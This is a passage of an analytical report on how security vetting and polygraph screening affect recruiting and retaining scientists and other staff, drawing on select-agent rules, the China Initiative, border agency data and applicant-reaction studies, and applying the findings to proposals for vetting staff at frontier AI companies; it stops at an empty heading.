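The select-agent rules govern American research on germs and toxins that could serve as weapons, such as anthrax and the Ebola virus. Congress tightened them in 2001 and 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores, killing five people. The new laws barred several groups from handling these materials, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and citizens of some countries. Everyone who needed access had to pass a "security risk assessment", in which the FBI checked whether they belonged to a barred group.

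The FBI check required by the Federal Select Agent Program is much lighter than a security clearance. The FBI had a backlog of 3,855 applications in November 2003, but by the end of 2004 it was usually finishing them within 45 days. Few people fail the check. In 2024, the program had 8,902 active assessments and denied access to 18 people.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) examined whether the laws had harmed research. They analysed papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, using papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, as a comparison.

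The two regulated fields grew, publishing more papers a year and attracting more authors and institutions. But their authors also came and went faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, notes that many of the newcomers did not stay, and suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. This is plausible because a fast-growing field takes on many students, and most students move on with or without vetting.

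Morse mentions that more than one prominent researcher publicly gave up work on these germs rather than comply. He also thinks that people who entered the field after the rules took effect may have accepted them more easily. The Redmond panel had said something similar about mathematicians at the National Security Agency. However, Morse was not a neutral judge, because he worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps to run the scheme, and had co-chaired the committee that designed its original version.

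Dias and colleagues found a clearer change in how many papers the government got for its money:

| Germ | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper | Increase relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

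The last two columns are calculated from the published averages. Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure removes the general trend and leaves a 3.7-fold increase for anthrax and a 1.5-fold increase for Ebola.

Even these lower figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. After the 2001 attacks, the government sharply increased funding for research on possible biological weapons. Because papers take years to appear, papers per dollar would have fallen for a while even without the new rules. *Klebsiella* research did not have the same surge in funding, so the comparison does not correct for this. The researchers also acknowledged that they could not match funding to particular papers, according to CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010). Morse adds that they did not account for the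 rising cost of laboratory animals and high-containment laboratories.

Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, blamed paperwork. She says in Grant, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that some researchers told her their work took twice as long, and that laboratories were spending research money on cameras, guards and walls. These complaints are more about record-keeping and physical security than the vetting of people. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these germs, and they rated the security risk assessment as the most effective part of the rules. But the respondents were still working in the field, and those who disliked the rules most may have already left.

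Vetting delayed new staff at one laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, told Grant that she waited about a month for access to its highest-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, newcomers waited six to nine months just to enter the laboratory where they trained, because of background checks and psychological and medical tests. A researcher on a three-year contract would lose the extra five to eight months, or 14% to 22% of the contract, unless there was other useful work to do. The Army's rules were stricter than the national ones, so most biologists probably waited less.

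Around 2012 the government added continuing checks on the suitability of people who worked with the 13 most dangerous germs and toxins. Morse writes that more than 13,000 people had approval to work with select agents at the end of 2012. By 2024 the number had fallen by about a third, to 8,902. The stricter checks may have contributed, but so may changes in funding and in the list of regulated germs, and nobody appears to have separated their effects.

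### Scientists of Chinese descent

From 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against spying for the Chinese government. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, and some of the cases collapsed, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

The China Initiative consisted of investigations and prosecutions rather than vetting. A scientist could not clear the matter up by passing a check, and the possible penalties were far worse than losing access to a project, so the reaction was probably stronger than routine vetting would produce. The case is more relevant to how researchers respond when the authorities treat their foreign ties as suspicious, which can also happen in background investigations and counterintelligence-scope polygraphs.

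In *Caught in the Crossfire*, later published in PNAS, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) used the addresses scientists gave on more than 2.3 million papers to track departures. They inferred a move when someone published from an American university and later from a Chinese one, and found that the number of Chinese-origin scientists returning to China rose steadily. They also surveyed about 1,300 tenured and tenure-track scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Many described fear and anxiety that led them to consider leaving the United States or to stop applying for federal grants.

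The two findings support each other, since scientists said they were thinking of leaving and the number who left was rising. But departures had begun accelerating around 2010, eight years before the China Initiative, so something else must have started the rise. Part of it may reflect growth in the number of scientists who could leave. If a group grows by 10% a year and a constant share of it leaves, departures also grow by 10% a year and nearly double in seven years. To attribute departures to the Initiative, researchers would need to show that the share leaving rose more after 2018 than it did among similar scientists from other countries.

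A comparison is also necessary because many scientists leave the United States anyway. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed people with American science doctorates over four decades and found that a quarter eventually left the country. They also found that the United States keeps some of the benefit of a scientist's work after the scientist emigrates, although its share of the patent citations to that work falls from 70% to 50%.

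*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. Nearly half had seven years of faculty experience or less, which the authors took as a sign that tensions with China had damaged the group, particularly its older members. Their own growth figure of about 10% a year offers a simpler explanation. In a group that grows at that rate and loses nobody, the share with seven years or less is

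1 − 1/1.1⁷ ≈ 0.49, or 49%.

The professors' ages can therefore be explained without an exodus. The data also exclude anyone who had left, so they cannot be used to measure departures. They do show that hundreds of computer scientists of Chinese descent took faculty jobs in the United States after the Initiative began.

Other scientists stayed but published less. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, ran its own investigations into scientists' links with China. According to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, researchers who had previously worked with Chinese partners later published fewer life-science papers, and their work had less impact. The study also included interviews with 12 scientists, only about half of them of Chinese heritage. Most said that their research had suffered, and they were reluctant to start or continue projects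 with Chinese institutions. Two had lost their funding for several years. The drop in papers may therefore reflect lost funding and collaborators as well as fear.

### Applicants to the US border agency

A 2010 law required US Customs and Border Protection to polygraph all applicants for its law-enforcement jobs. Most take a full-scope test. These applicants are not scientists, and they are seeking jobs rather than trying to keep them. But the agency tests so many people that its records show better than any laboratory's how many applicants an employer can lose during screening.

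Customs and Border Protection was testing about 15% of applicants by the end of 2009, and 60% of those tested failed, according to *Customs and Border Protection Polygraph Failure Rate Pegged at 60%*, a page on a site that campaigns against polygraphs. The agency argued that testing every applicant would save money on background investigations, which cost an average of $3,200 each. It said that fewer than 1% of applicants who passed the polygraph later failed the investigation, compared with about 22% of those who had not taken the test (Federation of American Scientists).

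These figures also show how many extra people the polygraph removed, if tested and untested applicants are alike. Without a polygraph, investigators reject 22 of every 100 applicants. With one, 60 fail the test, and the 60 must include almost all of the 22 whom investigators would have rejected anyway, because hardly anyone who passes is rejected later. The polygraph therefore removes about 38 people whom investigators would have cleared. Some of the 38 may have committed offences that an investigation would miss, but others may have been honest people who reacted badly to the test.

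GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2024) reports that 25% of the agency's applicants passed the polygraph in fiscal years 2015 to 2017. From 2018 on, the annual pass rate ranged from 28% to 40%.

| Agency | Polygraph pass rate | Share of all applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection | 28–40%, depending on the year | 1.8–4.0%, depending on the job |
| Secret Service | 36% | 1.7% |
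| Drug Enforcement Administration | 56% | 7.4% |
| FBI | 66% | 3.1% |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | No polygraph | 3.6% |

Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which does not use a polygraph, hired a smaller share of its applicants than the Drug Enforcement Administration, which does. At Customs and Border Protection, the polygraph is one of nearly a dozen steps in the hiring process, and most applicants drop out or fail. If everyone had passed the polygraph and done as well in the other steps as those who actually passed, the share of applicants hired as Border Patrol agents would have risen from 1.8% to roughly 5%. The figures cover fiscal years 2018 to 2023, except those for Customs and Border Protection, which run to early 2024.

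About two-thirds of applicants failed the border agency's polygraph test. At least 39% of those who failed had admitted something disqualifying, such as drug use or another crime. That leaves up to 41 of every 100 people tested who failed without such an admission, and nobody knows how many of them were lying. Union officials told GAO that some applicants had failed the border agency's test but passed one at another federal agency.

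A former CIA officer who oversaw vetting writes in Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that agencies have halted clearances because candidates reacted strongly to polygraph questions about past drug use or foreign contacts, even though nobody documented any disqualifying behaviour. He adds that nervous candidates sometimes volunteer minor matters that make them look less trustworthy.

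Customs and Border Protection generally missed its staffing targets from 2013 to 2017, when its polygraph pass rate was lowest. The Border Patrol, which is part of the agency, met its targets from 2018 to 2020 but fell short from 2021 to early 2024, even though the agency was making the polygraph easier to pass. Officials blamed their recruiting problems on remote postings, the pandemic and the public's poor opinion of law enforcement. The polygraph made posts harder to fill, but other factors also contributed to the vacancies and may have mattered more.

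In January 2023 the agency changed the test's format, separating the questions about drugs from those about serious crime. In April it introduced a counterintelligence-scope test for people joining at higher grades, most of them air and marine agents. In May it reduced the required time between last using marijuana and applying from two years to 90 days. GAO reported that pass rates generally improved after changes like these, but the annual rate still did not exceed 40%. Because all three changes came within five months, it is impossible to tell how much the new format helped.

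The share of air and marine applicants hired rose from 1% in 2013–2017 to 4% in 2018–2024. The narrower test can't explain much of the increase, because it was used only in the last of those years. GAO does not give separate pass rates for the two tests, which would better indicate how many scientists a counterintelligence-scope polygraph might remove. The Energy Department expected only about 2% of results from such a test at the weapons laboratories to be positive.

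The agency had more success in speeding up the process. The polygraph stage took 53 days in 2018 and 19 days in 2023. Examiners had begun consulting an adjudicator as soon as an applicant admitted something serious, so the agency did not call back people it would reject. According to *Government watchdog* (Giaritelli, 2017), the agency had previously wasted more than $5 million testing applicants who had already made disqualifying admissions. A shorter wait should also mean that fewer good applicants take another job first.

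### The leak investigations of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration ordered polygraph tests across the executive branch to find out who had leaked information. In 2026 investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, after journalists reported that the Iran war had caused shortages of munitions (Swan, Entous and Haberman, in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*). According to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*, those tested that summer included some of the highest-ranking officers, and nobody failed the questions about leaking to the media.

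There seem to be no published figures on how many people resigned or changed jobs because of these tests in either year. Even with figures, it would be hard to learn much from the Joint Staff tests. At the weapons laboratories' usual attrition of 4% a year, two people in a group of 50 would leave without any polygraph, so one or two extra departures would not show that the tests had an effect. Investigators also used these polygraphs to look into particular leaks, not to screen employees, and many of the people they tested already held posts in which polygraphs are routine.

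### Who left, who slowed down and who never got in

| Workforce | People who left | People who stayed but did less | People screened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory staff | No published count; 28 sued | Not measured | No published count |
| Biologists working on anthrax and Ebola | Higher turnover of authors, but more newcomers | Cost per paper rose 2.3 to 5.7 times, partly for other reasons | 18 refused access in 2024 |
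| Scientists of Chinese descent or with Chinese partners | More returned to China, a trend from about 2010 | Fewer life-science papers by those with Chinese partners | No entry check |
| Border agency applicants | Withdrawals over the polygraph not counted separately | Does not apply | About two-thirds of those tested |

People seem to have been most willing to leave when they could continue their careers. A biologist who disliked the select-agent rules could study another germ, often in the same building. A scientist from China might have a good university post waiting in China. But no other employer could offer the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's engineers the Cassini mission, and the objectors at the laboratory went to court to keep their jobs. Similarly, Sandia's staff had been several times as likely to say they would transfer as resign.

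Lost productivity can outweigh departures, and resignation figures don't capture it. If 2% of a laboratory's scientists resign and the others carry on as before, the laboratory loses about 2% of its output until it replaces them. The relative cost of Ebola papers rose 1.5-fold, so each dollar bought about a third fewer papers. If the rules caused only a quarter of that drop, they still cut output per dollar by about 8%.

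The share of people screened out varies widely, from 18 among thousands of biologists to two-thirds of border applicants. The biologists faced a records check against a short list of disqualifying facts, and most had known for years that they would qualify. The border agency uses a polygraph to ask young applicants about drugs and crime. Scientists facing a full-scope polygraph would probably do better than those applicants. GAO lists age, education and professional experience among the possible reasons pass rates vary between agencies, though even at the FBI a third of applicants fail.

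Border officials believe they lose thousands of candidates a year over marijuana alone, counting both those the agency rejects and those who never apply.

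## Surveys and experiments with people who might apply

Border officials can only guess how many people their marijuana rules deter from applying. To learn about people who never apply, researchers have to survey the public or show volunteers descriptions of hypothetical jobs. Both methods mostly record what people say they would do.

Surveys of would-be government workers often group four deterrents together. Some people cannot or will not wait months for a clearance. Some find the questions or the polygraph intrusive, and some expect to fail. Others could pass but do not want to follow a clearance's rules, such as the ban on illegal drugs. Faster checks may win back people deterred by the wait, but not people who consider a polygraph insulting.

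### Rules on cannabis

*(Uncleared) and Confused* reports a February 2023 poll of 905 Americans aged 18 to 30. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment website for people with security clearances, ran the poll with a charity called the Intelligence and National Security Foundation. The respondents came from a commercial survey panel and lived or studied in Washington or one of six states.

Respondents to the poll said whether any of six requirements would prevent them from applying for a job. Having to report drug or alcohol use would stop 21%, and having to report mental health problems would stop 20%. The polygraph, the wait for a clearance, the background investigation and the need to report foreign relatives would each stop between 9% and 19%. Forty-six percent said that none of the six would stop them.

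Kyzer (2023), in *Drug Use Confusion Trips Up Cleared Candidates*, stressed that reporting marijuana use ranked above the polygraph. But the question also covered alcohol and other drugs. The margin of error was about three percentage points, so the top few requirements may be tied.

Even the upper end of the polygraph's range, 19%, is below the 27% of Sandia's technical staff who said they would not have applied if the job had required a polygraph. But most of the young people in the poll were not scientists. Of those who had a degree or were studying for one, 37% were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

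News reports gave several different figures for the effect of the marijuana rules. The headline of Marijuana Moment's *One In Four Young Adults Say Federal Marijuana Employment Policies Prevent Them* used 25%, but its first sentence used 30%. The figures come from different questions:

| Share | What respondents said |
|---|---|
| 20% | They had decided not to apply for a job with a clearance because of the marijuana policy |
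| 10% | They had withdrawn an application because of it |
| 21% | Having to report drug or alcohol use would prevent them from applying |
| 25% | The marijuana policy would prevent them from seeking a job with a clearance |

The 30% is the sum of the first two rows, but people could tick both answers. Since 71% ticked neither, about 29% had done at least one. INSA's *New INSF and ClearanceJobs Paper* (2023) used "1 in 5", which matches the 20% or the 21%. The 25% is the most useful figure for predicting behaviour under the rules, because the pollsters explained the rules before asking that question.

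The answers about past decisions are hard to believe. About 90 of the 905 respondents said they had withdrawn an application because of the marijuana policy, but only 4% of respondents could correctly identify the policy for both applicants and clearance holders, and 37% thought that marijuana use did not affect eligibility. Some of the 90 may have meant that they once looked at a job and lost interest.

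The poll also included people who might never have applied under any rules. When asked whether they would consider a job with a clearance, 55% said yes, 24% said maybe, 13% said no and 8% were unsure. ClearanceJobs does not report how many of the 21% who said no or were unsure are also among the 25% whom the policy would stop. If all of them are, the policy would stop 5% of the realistic pool, meaning those who said yes or maybe (4 of 79 percentage points). If none of them are, it would stop 32% of that pool (25 of 79).

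The marijuana policy would deter 25%, but only 18% said they would not stop using the drug to improve their chances of a clearance. The rest of the 25% may have worried about their past use or disliked being asked about it.

ClearanceJobs sells recruiting services to employers and advertised them on the last page of its report, so it benefits if employers believe that cleared staff are hard to find. It did publish its questions and method, which lets readers check the headline findings. But the report got the clearance rules wrong despite the company's specialist knowledge, so it is not surprising that most 20-year-olds did too. The report claimed that a 2023 law stopped agencies from refusing clearances over past drug use. According to Federal News Network, opposition from Republican senators had kept that provision out of the final bill.

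### Fear of rejection

In spring 2023, Leidos, a defence contractor that needs cleared staff, commissioned a survey of 300 Americans aged 18 to 45 who were interested in applying within three years for a job with a clearance (Defense One, 2023). Leidos also interviewed 16 current and former clearance holders.

Nearly two-thirds of respondents were at least somewhat worried that investigators would consider their mental health history, and 48% thought a current mental health problem could count against an applicant. FEDagent's *Stigmas Still Exist Around Mental Health and Security Clearance Process* reports that more people expected harm from current mental health problems than from having worked for a foreign government.

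Most respondents nevertheless said they were comfortable disclosing their history. Federal News Network reports the share as 92% and ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Releases Study on Mental Health Stigma, Mistrust in Security Clearance Process* reports 89%, possibly because the questions were worded differently. FEDagent gives 81%, but only for people who had sought treatment.

Everyone in the Leidos survey was already interested in applying, so it cannot show how many people this fear keeps away, but it does show that many applicants misjudge the risk. Officials told Federal News Network that agencies refuse or revoke very few clearances solely on psychological grounds. Applicants who learned this would have less to fear, but accurate information about the polygraph might make them more afraid, because about two-thirds of applicants to the border agency fail it.

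### Delay

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute, studied people interested in national security careers. It held focus groups in early 2022, surveyed about 120 people, and published the results in August 2023. A charitable foundation paid for the work.

One survey question was whether respondents would prefer a government job on a subject they cared about or a private-sector job doing similar work for twice the salary. Respondents split evenly. Some who chose the private job said in discussions that, besides the salary, they had considered the wait for a clearance, which could put years between a government job offer and the first day of work.

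The survey question did not mention vetting, so the even split does not measure how many people vetting delays deter. The focus groups were more informative about how these delays deter people. One graduate had spent two government-funded fellowships abroad learning a language the government needed, then waited more than two years to be hired because of the time overseas. A student accepted a summer internship and rented a place in Washington, but could not start because the clearance was late.

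The average wait for a first top secret clearance fell from 400 days in 2019 to 170 days in 2021, according to CNAS. Someone who could earn $100,000 a year elsewhere would give up about $47,000 by going 170 days without work. Most people would take another job while they waited, and some would stay in it.

The best evidence about technical staff comes from a study that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory completed for the Defense Department in December 2022. It covered researchers in fields such as quantum science and hypersonic flight. The team read earlier research, analysed job advertisements, and interviewed personnel staff at military laboratories and at the Applied Physics Laboratory. The study is an appendix to the Department of Defense's *Mechanisms for Attracting and Retaining High Quality Talent* (2024).

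The team found that long waits for clearances could place a heavy financial burden on candidates and deter them from pursuing the jobs. People with foreign relatives, foreign travel or student debt might expect to wait even longer. The team did not estimate how many candidates the laboratories lost this way. Pay was another problem, because salary rules kept many government laboratories from matching private industry.

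About six in ten of the advertised jobs in hypersonics required a clearance, including every government post, 57% of industry posts and 8% of university posts. Industry placed 59% of the advertisements, government 26% and universities 15%. An engineer who wanted to avoid vetting and the wait it involves could therefore stay in the field, but would have fewer jobs to choose from.

A polygraph can add its own delay. Recruiters at a 2022 job fair at Fort Meade in Maryland told ClearanceJobs that getting a candidate through a full-scope polygraph could take months to a year. Some agencies would not accept another agency's test, and a candidate who had passed a counterintelligence-scope test could not fill a post that required a full-scope one. These are anecdotes on a recruitment company's website, but they suggest an agency could reduce some of the polygraph's harm to recruiting by hiring more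 examiners or accepting other agencies' results.

### Which deterrent matters most to technical people

Among technical people, delay is the vetting problem with the strongest evidence. That evidence includes the Applied Physics Laboratory's interviews and the accounts of the Livermore recruit who left after waiting 13 months and the virologists who waited six to nine months to start training.

But delay is also the easiest deterrent for an employer to notice. The personnel office knows why a candidate who accepted an offer took another job in the eighth month of waiting, but nobody knows about the physicist who closed a web page because it mentioned a polygraph. Candidates can also easily cite the wait without admitting to drug use or a fear of failing. The interviews may therefore overstate the importance of delay compared with the other three deterrents.

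There is less evidence on intrusion. Walsh and colleagues write that younger applicants may see questions about marijuana, foreign friends and debts as intrusive or unfair if nobody explains why investigators ask them. Many applicants look for answers on social media or from AI chatbots, which can mislead them. One vetting specialist told the researchers there was a lot of misinformation, "particularly about polygraphs". Some people put off by the polygraph may therefore be expecting a harsher test than they would face.

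Studies have examined fear of rejection and rules on conduct mainly among young people in general or people already planning to apply, and scientists may differ from both groups. No published survey since Sandia's in 1999 appears to have asked scientists about the polygraph separately from the rest of vetting.

### Experiments with drug tests

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how a polygraph requirement affects scientists' willingness to apply. The closest substitutes are experiments on employee drug testing, which, like polygraph screening, is used on people who are under no particular suspicion and sometimes produces false positives.

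In *Experimental Test of the Impact of Drug-testing Programs* (Crant and Bateman, 1990), 163 undergraduates read descriptions of a possible employer. The descriptions varied in whether the company tested its staff for drugs and in how much it seemed to need testing, based on its rates of accidents, absence and theft. Students thought better of companies that did not test and were more inclined to apply to them.

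The students also preferred companies that had no need for testing. This makes it harder for an employer to justify its checks, because a laboratory that cites stolen secrets as its reason for using the polygraph also tells recruits that it has had a spy scandal.

The effect of drug testing on students' attitudes also depended on what they thought other people would approve of. If the same is true of polygraphs, opposition may lead to more opposition. A young physicist who might otherwise have accepted the test could think worse of it at a laboratory where colleagues wore buttons against it.

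Average approval of drug testing can hide strong disagreement. *College Students' Attitudes Toward Employee Drug Testing Programs* (1990) found that some students strongly accepted almost every aspect of testing while others strongly rejected it. Students' qualifications and politics made no apparent difference to their views, but those who used drugs more often were less likely to approve. An employer that tests for drugs may therefore lose a small group of applicants who strongly object, including some of the drug users it meant to exclude. A counterintelligence-scope polygraph does not ask about drugs, so it gives drug users less reason to stay away.

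### What makes a check acceptable

In *Applicant Reactions to Alternative Selection Procedures*, Rynes and Connerley (1993) interviewed 41 job seekers about why they liked or disliked different hiring methods. Their most common reasons were whether they trusted the employer to interpret the results correctly, whether the employer needed the information, and how well they expected to do.

The researchers then asked 390 students to rate 13 methods on scales from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The overall reaction combines a student's attitude to the company with the student's motivation to pursue a job there.

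| Method | Overall reaction | Trust in the evaluation | Expect to do well | Employer needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview that simulates the job | 5.12 | 5.14 | 5.40 | 5.38 |
| Reference checks | 4.78 | 4.80 | 5.89 | 4.91 |
| Drug test | 3.82 | 3.71 | 6.22 | 4.18 |
| Honesty test | 3.80 | 3.43 | 5.67 | 4.01 |
| Handwriting analysis | 2.95 | 2.42 | 4.31 | 2.21 |

Students gave the highest ratings to selection methods that resembled the job. Rynes and Connerley also describe an earlier study in which 184 students read a recruiting brochure that named one of three selection methods. Those whose brochure described a simulation of office work expressed the strongest intention to apply.

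Students were more confident of doing well on the drug test than on any other method, but they still rated it slightly below neutral. These ratings suggest that, contrary to what officials often assume, some people with nothing to hide do mind being tested, perhaps because they do not trust the employer to read the result correctly.

Potential applicants viewed reference checks much more favourably than drug or honesty tests. Background investigations also rely partly on conversations with people who know the candidate, so scientists may tolerate them more readily than polygraphs. But an investigator's questions to neighbours about drinking and foreign friends are much more intrusive than an employer's call to a professor.

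The study did not include a polygraph, and 81% of the students were studying business. Each student rated everything in one sitting, so someone who disliked drug tests may have given them low marks on every scale, which would make distrust look like the cause of the dislike.

Kravitz and Brock (1997), in *Evaluations of drug-testing programs*, varied the accuracy of the drug test in the descriptions that students read. In three experiments, students rated a testing programme lower when it had a higher rate of false positives, and higher when a positive result led to treatment rather than dismissal. The rate of false negatives (drug users whom the test missed) had no consistent effect.

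This is the closest experimental support for the weapons scientists' complaint that the polygraph would wrongly accuse loyal people. Students who had no stake in the matter reacted to the same flaw in drug tests. The result also suggests why the Energy Department's lenient test caused less trouble than many scientists expected. The Department had reduced false accusations, which people object to, but let more guilty people pass, an error that people tend to overlook.

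In a thesis on job applicants and drug testing, Sujak found that the confidentiality of results also affected people's intention to apply, partly because it made the programme seem fairer. William Tong, the Livermore employee, had a similar concern about the polygraph, fearing that word of a refusal would leak out.

### Whether explanation would have helped

Employers can improve how applicants feel about a test by explaining it. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of earlier studies. According to *Explain away* (2009), a summary on a blog about hiring tests, applicants who received an explanation thought the process was fairer, had a better view of the employer and were more motivated to do well. Explanations improved perceived fairness more for personality tests than for tests of reasoning.

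*Using Pre-Test Explanations to Improve Test-Taker Reactions* (McCarthy, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) reports a later online experiment with 269 working adults. Giving participants an explanation before a test made the process seem more open and respectful and reassured them.

These findings support the Redmond panel's advice that the Energy Department should explain its polygraph programme better. An early explanation could have corrected false beliefs about who would be tested and what examiners would ask.

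But the scientists mainly objected that the test did not work. Based on Kravitz and Brock's findings, people should like the test less when they are told clearly about its errors, such as the early results presented at Livermore, in which it misjudged one in eight truthful people.

The polygraph would probably have scored poorly with weapons scientists on all three beliefs that Rynes and Connerley measured. The scientists distrusted the evaluation, only 30% of those surveyed at Sandia expected the tests to improve security, and an honest person could not be sure of passing. Explaining the polygraph could do little to reduce distrust of the evaluation unless the test became more accurate.

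Employers who wanted to justify drug testing had little good evidence that it made workers more productive. *Impact of Drug-Testing Programs on Productivity*, a review of the research, found few systematic studies of the question, and many of those had serious flaws.

The Department had more room to change what followed a bad result. Students preferred treatment to dismissal, and the nearest equivalent for a polygraph is a promise, which the Department eventually made, that nobody will lose a job or access to secrets because of the test alone. A physicist who doubted the test's accuracy could still believe that promise, provided that managers kept it.

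### Whether people act on their intentions

Researchers have good reasons to think that unpopular hiring methods drive applicants away. Hausknecht, Day and Thomas (2004), in *Applicant Reactions to Selection Procedures*, suggested that people who find a process invasive may think less of the employer, turn down its offers and warn others away. Showing that applicants do these things is harder. *Applicant Perspectives During Selection*, a review of the field, began by trying to answer critics who questioned whether applicants' reactions mattered to employers at all.

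The drug-testing experiments measured ratings and intentions, not real applications. *To justify or excuse?* (2003), which combined 54 samples, comes somewhat closer to behaviour. It found that explanations for decisions strongly affected people's sense of fairness and responses such as cooperation, retaliation and withdrawal. But it covered many kinds of decision, not only hiring, so it cannot show how many job applicants would drop out over a test.

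In the cannabis poll, 20% said they had decided not to apply, which is close to the 25% who said the policy would stop them. This agreement is a weak check, because both figures come from the same people on the same day and the 20% figure is doubtful for the reasons already given.

An agency could measure the effect directly by mentioning the polygraph in a random half of its online job advertisements and telling the remaining applicants about it before their interviews. The number of people who must see each version, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold, is roughly

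n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of viewers who apply without and with the mention. Suppose 2% of viewers normally apply. If the polygraph put off 27% of them, as the Sandia survey implied, the share would fall to 1.46%, and about 9,100 people would have to see each version. To detect a loss of 10%, the agency would need about 73,000 viewers for each. A large agency could reach that many people, but a laboratory looking for a few dozen weapons physicists could not.

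## What the evidence implies for frontier AI researchers

### How AI companies vet their staff now

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, resemble the weapons laboratories of 1999 in some ways. Their researchers are scarce and have other job offers, and officials fear that foreign governments will steal their work.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty the next month, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* notes that prosecutors charged him under a law on recording and did not accuse him of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. In January of that year, a court had convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets to benefit China.

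*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its most advanced AI laboratory in a building that other employees cannot enter. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly and monitors them for insider risk. None of the three companies appears to have published what its checks involve, or how many candidates fail them or withdraw.

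### What researchers and campaigners propose

Most proposals would add government help or government standards for vetting some staff. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), suggested that officials help companies vet employees through programmes like the one that screens transport workers, and that some staff get clearances so that the government could share intelligence about threats.

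*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, sets out five levels of protection for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. The top two levels include vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The study describes what each level would require and leaves companies to decide whether they need it.

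An essay published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls for two federal agencies to design screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. It acknowledges that this may require exceptions to employment law.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes vetting employees according to the harm they could do. Most would have only their immigration status checked and their names searched in official lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would also have their foreign contacts and business ties reviewed. The few who could copy a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it, would complete a detailed questionnaire modelled on the one for security clearances and undergo continuing checks.

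The proposals are not fully independent. Sella Nevo led an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights and co-wrote the 2026 study, and people who worked on the earlier report wrote the Institute for Progress essay. Neither that essay nor Just Security's article proposes a polygraph or estimates how many researchers its checks would drive away, although the article warns that treating every foreigner as a suspect would push talent abroad.

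As of the start of December 2026, no federal rule seems to require AI companies to vet their staff. Under a presidential memorandum issued in June, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies must form partnerships with willing AI companies and may offer them help with vetting, among other things.

Pressure for stronger measures is growing. The campaign group Humans First calls the lack of federal oversight, including of foreign nationals at AI companies, a national security threat, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on AI safety, cybersecurity and national security, but considers their scope and timing uncertain because the other party holds the White House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*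 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also found it unclear what form Congress's work on AI would take. The weapons laboratories' experience suggests that a spy scandal can quickly make a voluntary programme compulsory.

### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988

Under the 1988 Act, most private employers may not require, request or suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie-detector test, and they may not punish anyone for refusing. An AI company that screened its researchers by polygraph would normally break the law.

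The Act does not bind governments as employers, and it lets the federal government test some contractors' employees in its counterintelligence work. These include employees of contractors to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programmes, and of some other contractors with access to Top Secret information. The contractor exception is why the Energy Department could test weapons scientists who worked for the University of California.

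A private company may also ask an employee to take a polygraph while investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if it reasonably suspects that employee. A company that found a hidden recorder might qualify, but it could not use this exception to screen everyone with access to the room. Many states have their own lie-detector laws. Massachusetts forbids employers even to request a test, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI Hiring Tools As Lie Detectors* (2026).

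AI researchers could therefore face compulsory polygraphs in two ways. If their company took on classified work, the government could test the people who did it. Objectors could stay on commercial products, as long as the company had enough of that work for them. Congress could also pass a law extending polygraph testing to commercial research. Objectors might then have no similar work to move to, and more of them would have to choose between the test and their job.

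### What AI staff have said and done

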